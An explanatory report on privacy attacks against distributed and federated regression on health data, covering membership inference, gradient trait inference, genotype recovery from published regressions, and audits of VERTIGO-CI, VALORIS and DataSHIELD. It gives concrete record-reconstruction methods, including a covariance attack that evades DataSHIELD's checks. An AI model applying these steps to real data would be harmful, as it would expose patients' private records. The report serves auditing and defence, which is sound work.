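A patient may also have several records, and an attacker needs to recognise only one of them. Knolle and colleagues therefore gave each patient the score of their most exposed record. Under differential privacy for single records at $\varepsilon=1$, the attack's success against some of these patients still exceeded the limit that the guarantee sets for one record. A guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together would prevent this.

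The attacker doesn't always need a complete record. In the emergency-department data, some patients were easy to identify from basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

### Larger models

Larger models can expose many more people in the same dataset. For 16,523 photographs of skin conditions, Knolle and colleagues compared four networks by the share of patients for whom the attack had an AUC of at least 0.95:

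| Network | Image size in pixels | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | none |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The dataset did not contain patient identifiers, so these shares count each photograph as a different patient. The transformer had also been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary images, so the networks differ in more than size. The largest increase came when the same transformer was trained on more detailed images, which may let it memorize more about each patient. Chest X-rays showed a similar trend, but the attacks were generally less successful on that much larger dataset.

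Experiments on language models give a cleaner comparison of model sizes. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on web text. When every model trained once on 8.3 million texts, the attack identified more training texts as the models got larger. The researchers repeated this test 16 times for each model size.

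When Hayes and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, the trend disappeared. The AUC was 0.592 for the model with 10 million parameters, 0.699 for 85 million, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.654 for 604 million. They had expected roughly the same result at every size and could not fully explain the variation. A study that increases model and dataset size together can therefore easily give a misleading picture of the effect of either.

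### Why a smaller dataset can leak less

Hayes and colleagues also kept the model at 140 million parameters and trained it for one pass over datasets of 50,000 to 10 million texts. The attack's AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and fell below 0.7 for very small and very large datasets.

The decline for large datasets fits the earlier results, since each text has less influence on the model. The decline for small ones is more surprising, and Hayes and colleagues offer little explanation beyond the general influence of model size. It probably happens because the model barely learned anything. Under a common rule for language models, one of this size should be trained on about 7 million texts. A single pass through 50,000 texts is less than 1 percent of that, so the model may predict its training texts little better than new ones.

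If this is right, small datasets should leak much more when a model trains on them repeatedly. Other tests in the same study support this. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and the same kind of model for two passes over half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same.

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full dataset, after its only pass | 0.620 |
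| Half the dataset, after the first of two passes | 0.628 |
| Half the dataset, after the second pass | 0.744 |

Halving the dataset had almost no effect on leakage after one pass, but a second pass had a large effect. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained on half the data was only midway through its training schedule after the first pass. In another test, ten passes raised the attack's AUC on the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

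Texts from late in training were also easier to recognise, presumably because fewer later updates had weakened their influence on the model. Longer texts and those with more unusual words were often more exposed too.

A small hospital can therefore take little reassurance from the single-pass result, because IRLS and most neural-network training go through a small dataset many times.

Hayes and colleagues found that membership inference could often identify training texts that the model would almost never reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were in it. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting the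 right continuation.

### Traits that a whole batch shares

Larger batches usually make it harder to reconstruct a record from a gradient, but they can make it easier to learn something all the records have in common. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, tested this with an honest-but-curious attacker who sees gradients during training. In one test, a neural network learned to predict income from census records. Every batch contained records of either only men or only women, and the attacker had to work out which.

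The attacker has a copy of the network and a sample of records similar to the training data. They assemble many batches of men's records and many of women's, compute the gradient of each batch, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart. They then run the classifier on the gradient they received. With batches of 16, a sample of 1,000 records and gradients from several rounds, the attack reached an AUC of 0.999. Larger batches made the attack more accurate.

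Averaging explains this result, because it cancels individual differences and keeps the shared trait. Suppose that one entry of the gradient averages 0.1 for women and 0 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between individuals. An attacker who sees one person's gradient and uses the midpoint as a cut-off guesses that person's sex correctly only 54 percent of the time. The average over 100 people of the same sex has a standard deviation of 0.05, so an attacker who sees that average guesses their sex correctly 84 percent of the time.

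In the power law for membership, one record's effect shrinks as $1/S$ while the random variation shrinks as $1/\sqrt S$, so a record is harder to detect in a larger dataset. A shared trait's effect on the average doesn't shrink, so the ratio of the attacker's signal to the random variation grows with the square root of the batch size.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the attacker estimated the proportion of a batch with some trait, and when the attacker chose which of five people had supplied the data. The second attack threatens individuals directly. All the records on a phone usually belong to its owner, so a larger batch can make the owner easier to recognise even as it makes each record harder to reconstruct. For a hospital, the effect matters most when patients share a sensitive trait, such as a diagnosis. If the batch is a random mix of people, the attacker can learn about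 the mix but has no shared trait to attribute to everyone in it.

### Recovering genotypes from published regressions

In genetics, an attacker can reconstruct data from regression results if there are enough results relative to the number of people in the study. Geneticists often fit a separate linear regression for each pairing of a genetic variant with a measured trait, or *phenotype*, such as the level of a protein in the blood. They may publish all the coefficients and everyone's phenotypes but keep the genotypes secret. A person's genotype for a variant is the number of copies they carry of its rarer version (0, 1 or 2).

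Suppose a study has $N$ people, and $x_i$ is person $i$'s genotype for one variant. If the attacker also knows how common the variant is, the coefficient for phenotype $t$ reveals approximately the value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{it}\,x_i ,$$

where $y_{it}$ is person $i$'s published phenotype. This is one linear equation in $N$ unknowns, and every further phenotype gives another. The attack resembles the one by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, except that here the outcomes are public and the feature is secret.

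The attacker has $R$ independent equations, where $R$ is the number of phenotypes that are not combinations of the others. When $R=N$, ordinary algebra gives every genotype. Fewer equations can be enough because genotypes must be between 0 and 2. A linear program searches for values within those limits that satisfy all the equations.

The risk therefore depends on the ratio $R/N$, since a larger study has more unknowns but may also publish more phenotypes. In simulations with 300, 500 and 1,000 people, accuracy depended on this ratio and hardly at all on $N$. At a ratio of 0.85 or more, the program recovered every genotype. If a study publishes 500 independent phenotypes, its ratio is 1 with 500 people and 0.1 with 5,000, so the smaller study is far more exposed. But a study of 5,000 people would also reach the 0.85 threshold if it published 4,250 independent phenotypes, compared with 425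 for a study of 500.

Recovering rare variants takes fewer equations. For variants whose rarer version made up less than 10 percent of copies, a ratio above 0.5 was enough for complete recovery. In the extreme case, only one person in the study carries the rarer version, and has a single copy of it. The sum above then equals that person's phenotype, so one equation identifies the carrier if everyone's phenotype is different.

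An attacker can tell people apart at an even lower ratio. With 1,000 common variants, a ratio above 0.16 let the attacker recover enough of the easier variants to distinguish nearly everyone in the study. To identify the person behind a genetic profile, the attacker would still need some of that person's DNA data from another source.

Tests on real data gave mixed results. In a study of gene activity in the blood of 369 people, the attack recovered genotypes with more than 99 percent accuracy for 346 variants that had a frequency of at most 5 percent and more than one phenotype for every four people. Guessing that nobody carried the rarer version would have been right about 90 percent of the time or more, so the attack clearly revealed information beyond that guess. For a wider set of 17,568 variants with frequencies up to 10 percent, accuracy exceeded 80 percent for 93 percent of the variants.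 This is weaker evidence of leakage, because the same guess would be right at least 81 percent of the time for a typical variant in this set.

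## Audits of regression software used on health data

When a hospital joins a distributed regression, the software it installs determines which numbers are sent outside the hospital. Researchers have audited several of these programs, either by analyzing the messages they send or by attacking a running copy. An audit can prove that the messages are enough to reconstruct patients' records, but not that anyone has done so.

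### Releasing only the final result

By 2011, Fienberg, Hall and Nardi had warned in *Achieving Both Valid and Secure Logistic Regression Analysis on Aggregated Data* that sharing the intermediate values of a distributed fit creates an opportunity to compromise the combined data. In *A secure distributed logistic regression protocol* (2013), El Emam and colleagues warned that existing protocols can leak sensitive information and proposed a safer one for detecting rare side effects of drugs. Rare outcomes are particularly dangerous in ordinary IRLS because the first round exposes a lone case.

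Both papers use secure multiparty computation, in which the sites compute the result together but see only numbers that look random. In the version by Fienberg, Hall and Nardi, the sites split every intermediate quantity into random shares that add up to it. Suppose two sites hold the number 5 as shares of 17 and −12, and the number 8 as shares of 3 and 5. To add the numbers, each site adds its own two shares, which gives 20 and −7, and these add up to 13.

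Multiplying is harder because it needs products such as 17 × 5, whose factors are at different sites. The first site picks a random number, say 100. A cryptographic step then gives the second site 85 + 100 = 185 without revealing the 17 or the 100. The first site keeps −100, so the two sites now hold shares of 85.

Newton's method consists mostly of sums and products, but it also needs the logistic function. Fienberg, Hall and Nardi approximate this function either with secret comparisons, which are slow, or with many small steps that use only sums and products. The coefficients stay split into shares until the fit converges.

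Their security guarantee is that a site could convincingly imitate every message it receives, using only its own data and the final coefficients. The messages therefore reveal nothing more to the site, regardless of how many rounds the fit takes or how few patients it covers. The guarantee assumes that the sites follow the protocol and cannot break the encryption.

The drawback is computing time, which in tests of El Emam and colleagues' protocol grew in proportion to the size of the dataset but exponentially with the number of sites. It was short for up to five sites, but the COVID-19 network had eight.

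Neither method hides what the final coefficients reveal. Fienberg, Hall and Nardi state that they address leakage from the computation, not from its output. If only two hospitals take part, each can still work out the other's gradient from the coefficients, and anyone who sees the model before and after a deletion can compare the two versions.

A single model can also expose a patient. Suppose a logistic regression predicts death and includes a yes-or-no feature for a rare disease that only one patient has. A more extreme coefficient for that feature always improves the fit, so the coefficient grows in size until the program stops. Its sign then shows whether the patient died (positive) or survived (negative). Encrypting the rounds would not prevent this, because the final coefficients reveal the outcome. Protecting them requires differential privacy or a rule against publishing such extreme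 values.

### When sites hold different facts about the same people

A hospital may have patients' diagnoses while a laboratory has their test results. Statisticians call such data *vertically partitioned*. To fit one model, the organisations must combine information about each patient, so their messages often contain one number per patient. For survival models, *Verticox+* keeps the raw data at its source, but in every iteration each party still sends the central server a risk estimate for every patient.

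Repeated rounds can expose records even when a party receives only its own part of the gradient. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (2022) studies a party A that holds the outcomes and $d_A$ features, while party B holds other features of the same people. In each round, A receives

$$\frac{1}{4s}\sum_i f_i\,x_i^A ,$$

where $s$ is the batch size, $x_i^A$ is A's part of record $i$, and $f_i$ depends on both parties' data. If the batch has no more records than A has features, and those records are linearly independent, A can solve for each $f_i$. It then subtracts its own contribution and is left with B's contribution to that person's prediction.

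If B has only one feature, these contributions are all the same multiple of the patients' values, so A learns the values' ratios within the batch. Later epochs mix the patients into new batches, which links the ratios from different batches. A can then almost always recover B's exact values, apart from an overall sign. The number of epochs this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of patients, so a large dataset delays the attack only slightly.

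### The VERTIGO-CI audit

VERTIGO (2016) fits a logistic regression to vertically partitioned data, and VERTIGO-CI (2021) adds confidence intervals. Health Data Research Network Canada needed such a method for the multi-organisation studies it supports. *Revisiting VERTIGO and VERTIGO-CI*, a 2025 audit, examined what the sites send and found that the coordinator in VERTIGO-CI can reconstruct every patient's features.

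Both methods use a *dual* form of the regression, which has one parameter $\alpha_i$ for each patient instead of one for each feature. They also add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large coefficients. As *Revisiting VERTIGO and VERTIGO-CI* sets it out, VERTIGO-CI works like this:

1. Site $k$ sends the coordinator its *Gram matrix*, $X^{(k)}X^{(k)\top}$. It has a row and a column for every patient, and each entry is the product of two patients' records.
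2. The coordinator adds the matrices together and finds the $\alpha_i$ by a Newton-type method, with further messages to and from the sites in every round.
3. The sites use the final $\alpha_i$ to compute their coefficients and send these to the coordinator.
4. The sites send each patient's partial predictions to one site, which computes the patient's weight $v_i$, the same weight as in IRLS. It passes the weights on to the other sites.
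5. Each site sends the coordinator $X^{(k)\top}V^{1/2}$, where $V$ has the weights on its diagonal. The coordinator uses these matrices to calculate standard errors.

The fifth step exposes the records because each column of $X^{(k)\top}V^{1/2}$ is one patient's record multiplied by $\sqrt{v_i}$. A coordinator that knows the weights can recover each record by dividing its column by $\sqrt{v_i}$.

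The coordinator can compute the weights from the dual parameters. With outcomes $y_i$ coded as −1 and 1 and an intercept $\beta_0$, the solution satisfies

$$y_i(\beta_0+x_i^\top\beta)+\log\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}=0 .$$

This means that $\alpha_i$ is the probability the model gives to the outcome that patient $i$ did *not* have. For a patient who died it is $1-\mu_i$, and for a survivor it is $\mu_i$. In both cases,

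$$\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)=\mu_i(1-\mu_i)=v_i .$$

For example, suppose a patient is 70 years old and has a blood pressure of 130, and that $\alpha_i$ is 0.2. The weight is 0.16 and its square root is 0.4, so the site sends 28 and 52. The coordinator divides both by 0.4 and gets 70 and 130.

The coordinator does not need the dual parameters, because one site includes the intercept's column of ones in its fifth-step matrix, so one row of that matrix contains the square roots of the weights. The intercept exposes a single record in a gradient in the same way.

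Adding patients gives no protection, because each patient has a separate column. The number of rounds doesn't matter either, since the sites send these matrices once, after the fit has converged. The sites share them to calculate standard errors, which depend on products of features held at different sites. No site can calculate these products alone.

The fourth step can also leak data to another site. A site's partial prediction for a patient is $\exp(x_i^{(k)\top}\beta^{(k)})$. If the site has only one feature, anyone who receives this number and knows the published coefficient can take the logarithm, divide by the coefficient and get the patient's value for that feature.

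The audit relies only on algebra, so its result holds for any dataset on which VERTIGO-CI runs as its designers described. It doesn't show that any coordinator has carried out the division. A coordinator could do this on its own computer without sending the sites an unusual request, so the sites would have no way of noticing.

### Yes-or-no features in VERTIGO

The original VERTIGO has no fifth step, and the audit's finding about it is weaker. If a site has only yes-or-no features and shares its coefficients, the coordinator may be able to recover the site's patient records.

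For such a site, the Gram matrix is a table of counts. Its diagonal gives the number of conditions each patient has, and the other entries give the number that two patients share. Suppose a site records three conditions for three patients and sends

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first patient has two conditions. One of these is the second patient's only condition, and the third patient has the other. The coordinator now knows the pattern but not which condition is which.

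The coefficients can reveal which patients have which condition. In VERTIGO, the coefficient for a condition is the sum of $\alpha_i y_i$ over the patients who have it, divided by $\lambda$. If $\lambda=1$ and only the second patient survived, the dual parameters are about 0.385, 0.521 and 0.359. The coefficients are then about −0.14 for the condition that the first two patients share, 0.38 for the first patient's other condition, and 0.36 for the third patient's condition. If the site reports −0.14 for asthma, the first two patients have asthma.

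The method fails if several sets of records fit the counts and coefficients equally well. But extra patients can make the attack easier. For example, if one patient has only asthma, that patient's row in the Gram matrix has a 1 for everyone with asthma and a 0 for everyone else.

Records are harder to recover from the Gram matrix when the features are continuous. For any matrix $P$ that rotates or reflects the records, $XP$ has the same Gram matrix as $X$. If the features are binary, an attacker can rule out most of these alternatives because they contain values other than zero and one, but rotated blood-test results may still look plausible.

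### One-round alternatives

The auditors proposed a replacement, RidgeLog-V, that needs only one round of communication. In VERTIGO, the sites' later messages depend only on the Gram matrices, the outcomes and the dual parameters, all of which the coordinator already uses, so it can do those calculations itself. This saves work but does not make the data safer, because the extra rounds gave the coordinator no new information.

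RidgeLog-V also leaves the intercept out of the penalty, so the predicted number of deaths matches the actual number. It still uses Gram matrices and shares the outcomes with every site, so the warning about yes-or-no features probably applies to it too.

*VALORIS* (Camirand Lemyre, Domingue and colleagues, 2026), published in March by much of the same team, describes a method that keeps the outcomes at one site. Each site rescales its features to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sends their Gram matrix to the site with the outcomes. That site solves the dual problem and sends each of the others a vector from which it can work out its own coefficients, along with a matrix for the standard errors. The site with the outcomes adds random terms to this matrix to hide some of its contents, and these terms cancel out when the recipient uses the matrix.

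The first test used data from 97 children with chronic kidney disease at the Necker hospital in Paris. The model related eight features to kidney failure within two years. One site had the outcome, age, sex and two measures of kidney function, and the other had four blood-test results. Every coefficient and standard error matched those from an ordinary pooled regression to within 0.0001. On 13,677 hospital patients from the MIMIC-IV database, with 11 features at three sites, the largest difference was 0.00016.

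### What the VALORIS test rules out

Camirand Lemyre and colleagues assign *Privacy Level I* to an algorithm that never sends individual records. This level doesn't limit what a recipient could work out from the messages. *Privacy Level II* requires that, for every value in the data, at least one other possible dataset has a different value there and still fits everything disclosed. That dataset must also keep each feature's type, so a yes-or-no feature has to stay yes or no.

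For the Gram matrices, Level II is easy to prove. Changing the sign of every rescaled value leaves the Gram matrix the same, so at least one alternative dataset always exists. But if a site's only feature is a condition that 5 of the 97 children have, its Gram matrix divides the children into groups of 5 and 92. The only alternative dataset is the one in which the 92 have the condition. Anyone who knows that the condition is rare can rule this out, so the site's records are exposed even though it passes the test.

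The outcomes need a separate check for each dataset. Before replying, the site that holds them uses linear programming to test, for each patient, whether the opposite outcome would also fit the vector it is about to send. All the applications passed. The check gets slower as the number of patients grows. It also doesn't measure how likely the alternatives are, so a dataset can pass even if an attacker could be 99 percent sure of a patient's outcome.

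The analysis of published coefficients and standard errors also assumes that the site with the outcomes no longer has the Gram matrices or anything derived from them. An honest-but-curious site might keep both. Suppose another site has only one feature, age, with a mean of 50.3 and a coefficient of 0.05. For a 70-year-old patient, that site's vector contains $0.05 \times (70-50.3) = 0.985$. If the site that computed this vector keeps it and later sees the published coefficient, it can divide 0.985 by 0.05 and learn that the patient is 19.7 years older than average. If the paper also publishes the average age, as many medical papers do, the site can work out that the patient is 70.

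Camirand Lemyre and colleagues examine harsher cases in a supplement and let each site decide which results to disclose. A site with one feature has good reason not to share its coefficient with the site that holds the outcomes.

The test has several other limits:

- If all the features outside the attacker's own site are yes-or-no, the proof no longer guarantees Level II. In principle, the attacker could try every combination of zeros and ones, although this might take far too long.
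- The number of patients must be greater than $p(p+3)/2$, where $p$ is the number of features. The kidney model needs at least 45 children, so a clinic with 40 would fall outside the proof. The formula counts the coefficients plus the distinct entries of a $p \times p$ symmetric matrix, which *VALORIS* assumes, as a precaution, that the attacker knows.
- Outside information, such as a published average, is beyond the scope of the main analysis.

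The test can fail even when there is no leak, because the program may not find an alternative dataset that exists. Passing it proves only that nobody can identify the true dataset from the disclosed numbers alone. Differential privacy gives a much stronger guarantee, but the noise it adds would make the results less accurate.

### How many methods come with a privacy assessment

Domingue, Lévesque and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Health Research Integrating Complementary Data Sources*, reviewed methods for estimating confidence intervals or testing hypotheses on vertically partitioned data. They screened 2,887 articles and included 30. All but two called their method private, secure or something similar. The reference lists in the review show how far each article went:

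| Treatment of privacy | Articles |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Notes only that individual records stay where they are | 5 |
| Discusses whether someone could reconstruct records, without a full assessment | 13 |
| Assesses privacy, but not what all the outputs reveal together | 6 |
| Assesses what all the outputs reveal together | 4 |

VERTIGO-CI shows why auditors need to consider outputs together. A coordinator that has both a record multiplied by an unknown weight and a dual parameter can calculate the patient's age, although neither output reveals it alone.

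Six of the articles cover logistic regression. Only one of these includes a privacy assessment, and its method works only for exact logistic regression, a special form, with two sites.

Domingue and colleagues found very few uses of these methods on real health data. PopMedNet, a platform that several large health data networks reportedly use, implements one linear and one logistic regression method. Another system, D-CLEF, includes a logistic regression method whose description matches VERTIGO-CI. A study of stress used a different linear regression method to combine heart-rate and sleep data with overtime records. None of these methods came with a privacy assessment.

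Software that lacks an assessment doesn't necessarily leak data, and a hospital might commission its own assessment. The reviewers develop competing methods, but anyone can check their counts against the articles they reviewed. The review doesn't cover protocols like GLORE, in which every site has the same features for different patients.

### Reconstructing data from covariances

DataSHIELD is free software for analysing health data at several institutions without moving the records. An analyst sends commands to each institution's server, which runs them and returns summaries. The analyst therefore acts as the coordinator. For a logistic regression, the summaries include the gradient and the Hessian.

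Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) showed in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* how an analyst could reconstruct a whole column of data without fitting a model. The attack needs three ordinary functions: one that returns a mean, one that returns a covariance, and one that lets the analyst send a list of numbers to the server.

Suppose a server has the body mass index (BMI) of $n$ patients. The analyst sends a list $z$ with one number per patient and asks for its covariance with BMI, $x$. The answer is

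$$\text{Cov}(x,z)=\frac{z^\top x-n\,\bar x\,\bar z}{n-1},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar z$ are the means. The analyst knows everything here except $z^\top x$, so each answer gives one linear equation in the $n$ unknown BMIs. With $n$ linearly independent lists, the analyst can solve for all of them.

The simplest list has a 1 for one patient and a 0 for everyone else. With 250 patients and a mean BMI of 27, a covariance of 0.02 between this list and BMI means the patient marked 1 has a BMI of 27 + 249 × 0.02, or about 32. DataSHIELD would reject this list, because each value of a two-valued variable must occur at least three times. Huth and colleagues used random numbers instead, which passed every check.

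In a test on DataSHIELD 6.2.0 with a synthetic dataset, the attack recovered 250 BMIs with a largest error of $2\times10^{-12}$. The attack on genotypes is similar, but it depends on the study publishing enough phenotypes. In the DataSHIELD attack, the analyst can make up as many phenotypes as there are patients, so a larger dataset only takes longer to attack. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records.

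Adding fresh random noise to each answer does not stop an analyst who can repeat the same request, because averaging 1,000 answers reduces the typical error by a factor of about 32. Doing this for each of 250 patients would take 250,000 covariance requests, which should be easy to spot in a log.

A differential privacy budget stopped the attack but also prevented ordinary analysis. With $\varepsilon$ capped at about 1.1, computing a single covariance used up the whole budget, even with a lot of noise.

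Huth and colleagues also carried out the attack in TensorFlow Federated and built a proof of concept for platforms that run PyTorch models, such as NVIDIA FLARE. On those platforms, an attacker could hide the request in a series of simple regressions. If the program regresses BMI on a made-up list, the attacker can multiply the coefficient by the list's variance to get the covariance between the list and BMI. These platforms let users submit their own code, so protection depends on a reviewer noticing what the regressions are for.

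### DataSHIELD's response

Morgan and Hasenauer announced the problem on DataSHIELD's forum in *Vulnerability in federated analysis software*. They stressed that only a logged-in analyst with malicious intent could exploit it, and that the logs would record the attack.

Avraam, Burton and colleagues gave a fuller reply in *Statement* on 11 October 2022, distinguishing two kinds of disclosure. In *one-step* disclosure, a single command reveals individual data. An early version of one command, for example, printed every value of a continuous variable. Such a command looks like any other in the logs, so the developers have to change or remove the function. *Multi-step* disclosure, such as the covariance attack, needs several commands in a particular order, which a program could search for in the logs.

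According to the statement, the attack did not materially change data protection in studies with strong access agreements. These agreements forbid analysts to identify patients, and an analyst who breaks them can lose their job and future access to data. Huth and colleagues answer that security should not depend on the analyst's honesty alone. If institutions could rely on that honesty, they could give the analyst the records and would not need federated software.

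Both arguments have some merit. A named researcher with a career to protect is less likely to attack than an anonymous stranger, but an agreement doesn't stop someone who steals that researcher's password. If someone examines them, logs can also help establish whether an attack has happened, which is impossible with VERTIGO-CI. Neither side reports that anyone has used the covariance attack on real patients.

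The developers then worked with Huth and colleagues to find the functions that made the attack possible. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, whose authors include Huth, describe the resulting controls. The software now blocks those functions by default, including the one that sends an analyst's own numbers to the server. It also never returns residuals or predicted values for individual patients. These are its main default limits:

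| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Smallest count in a non-empty cell of a table | 3 |
| Smallest subset an analyst can create | 3 records |
| Largest number of parameters in a regression | 0.33 times the number of records |

Only the institution that holds the data can change these limits. It might lower the minimum count to 1 for a rare disease, where small counts are unavoidable, or raise it to 5 or 10, which are more common thresholds elsewhere.

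DataSHIELD's limit on parameters would block some of the attacks on IRLS. NVIDIA's Swiss site has 30 patients, so the limit there would be nine parameters, too few for the 14-parameter heart-disease model. The limit would always block the eigenvector attack, which recovers records from two Hessians, because that attack needs at least as many parameters as patients.

The limit does not guarantee safety. It allows a model with ten parameters to use data from as few as 31 patients, who have about 310 unknown values in total. Five rounds of gradients and Hessians contain 325 numbers, so counting equations doesn't rule out a full reconstruction.

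The limit on parameters also doesn't protect a site with thousands of patients and very few deaths. A rule that each outcome must occur at least three times, like the one for covariances, would stop the first round from exposing a single case. But the analyst would still learn the sum of the three records, which can be enough to reveal yes-or-no features.

Minimum group sizes don't prevent differencing, because an analyst could ask for the mean blood pressure of 5,000 patients, then of the same patients without one of them, and calculate that patient's blood pressure from the two results. DataSHIELD can block the functions used in known attacks of this kind, but its default setting allows them, presumably because researchers often need to define subgroups.

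Avraam and colleagues acknowledge that they can reduce the risk of disclosure but never eliminate it. In 2025 the DataSHIELD community was still developing a monitor to block multi-step attacks as they happen. Without one, an institution can use the logs to investigate an attack, but by then the analyst may already have the data.
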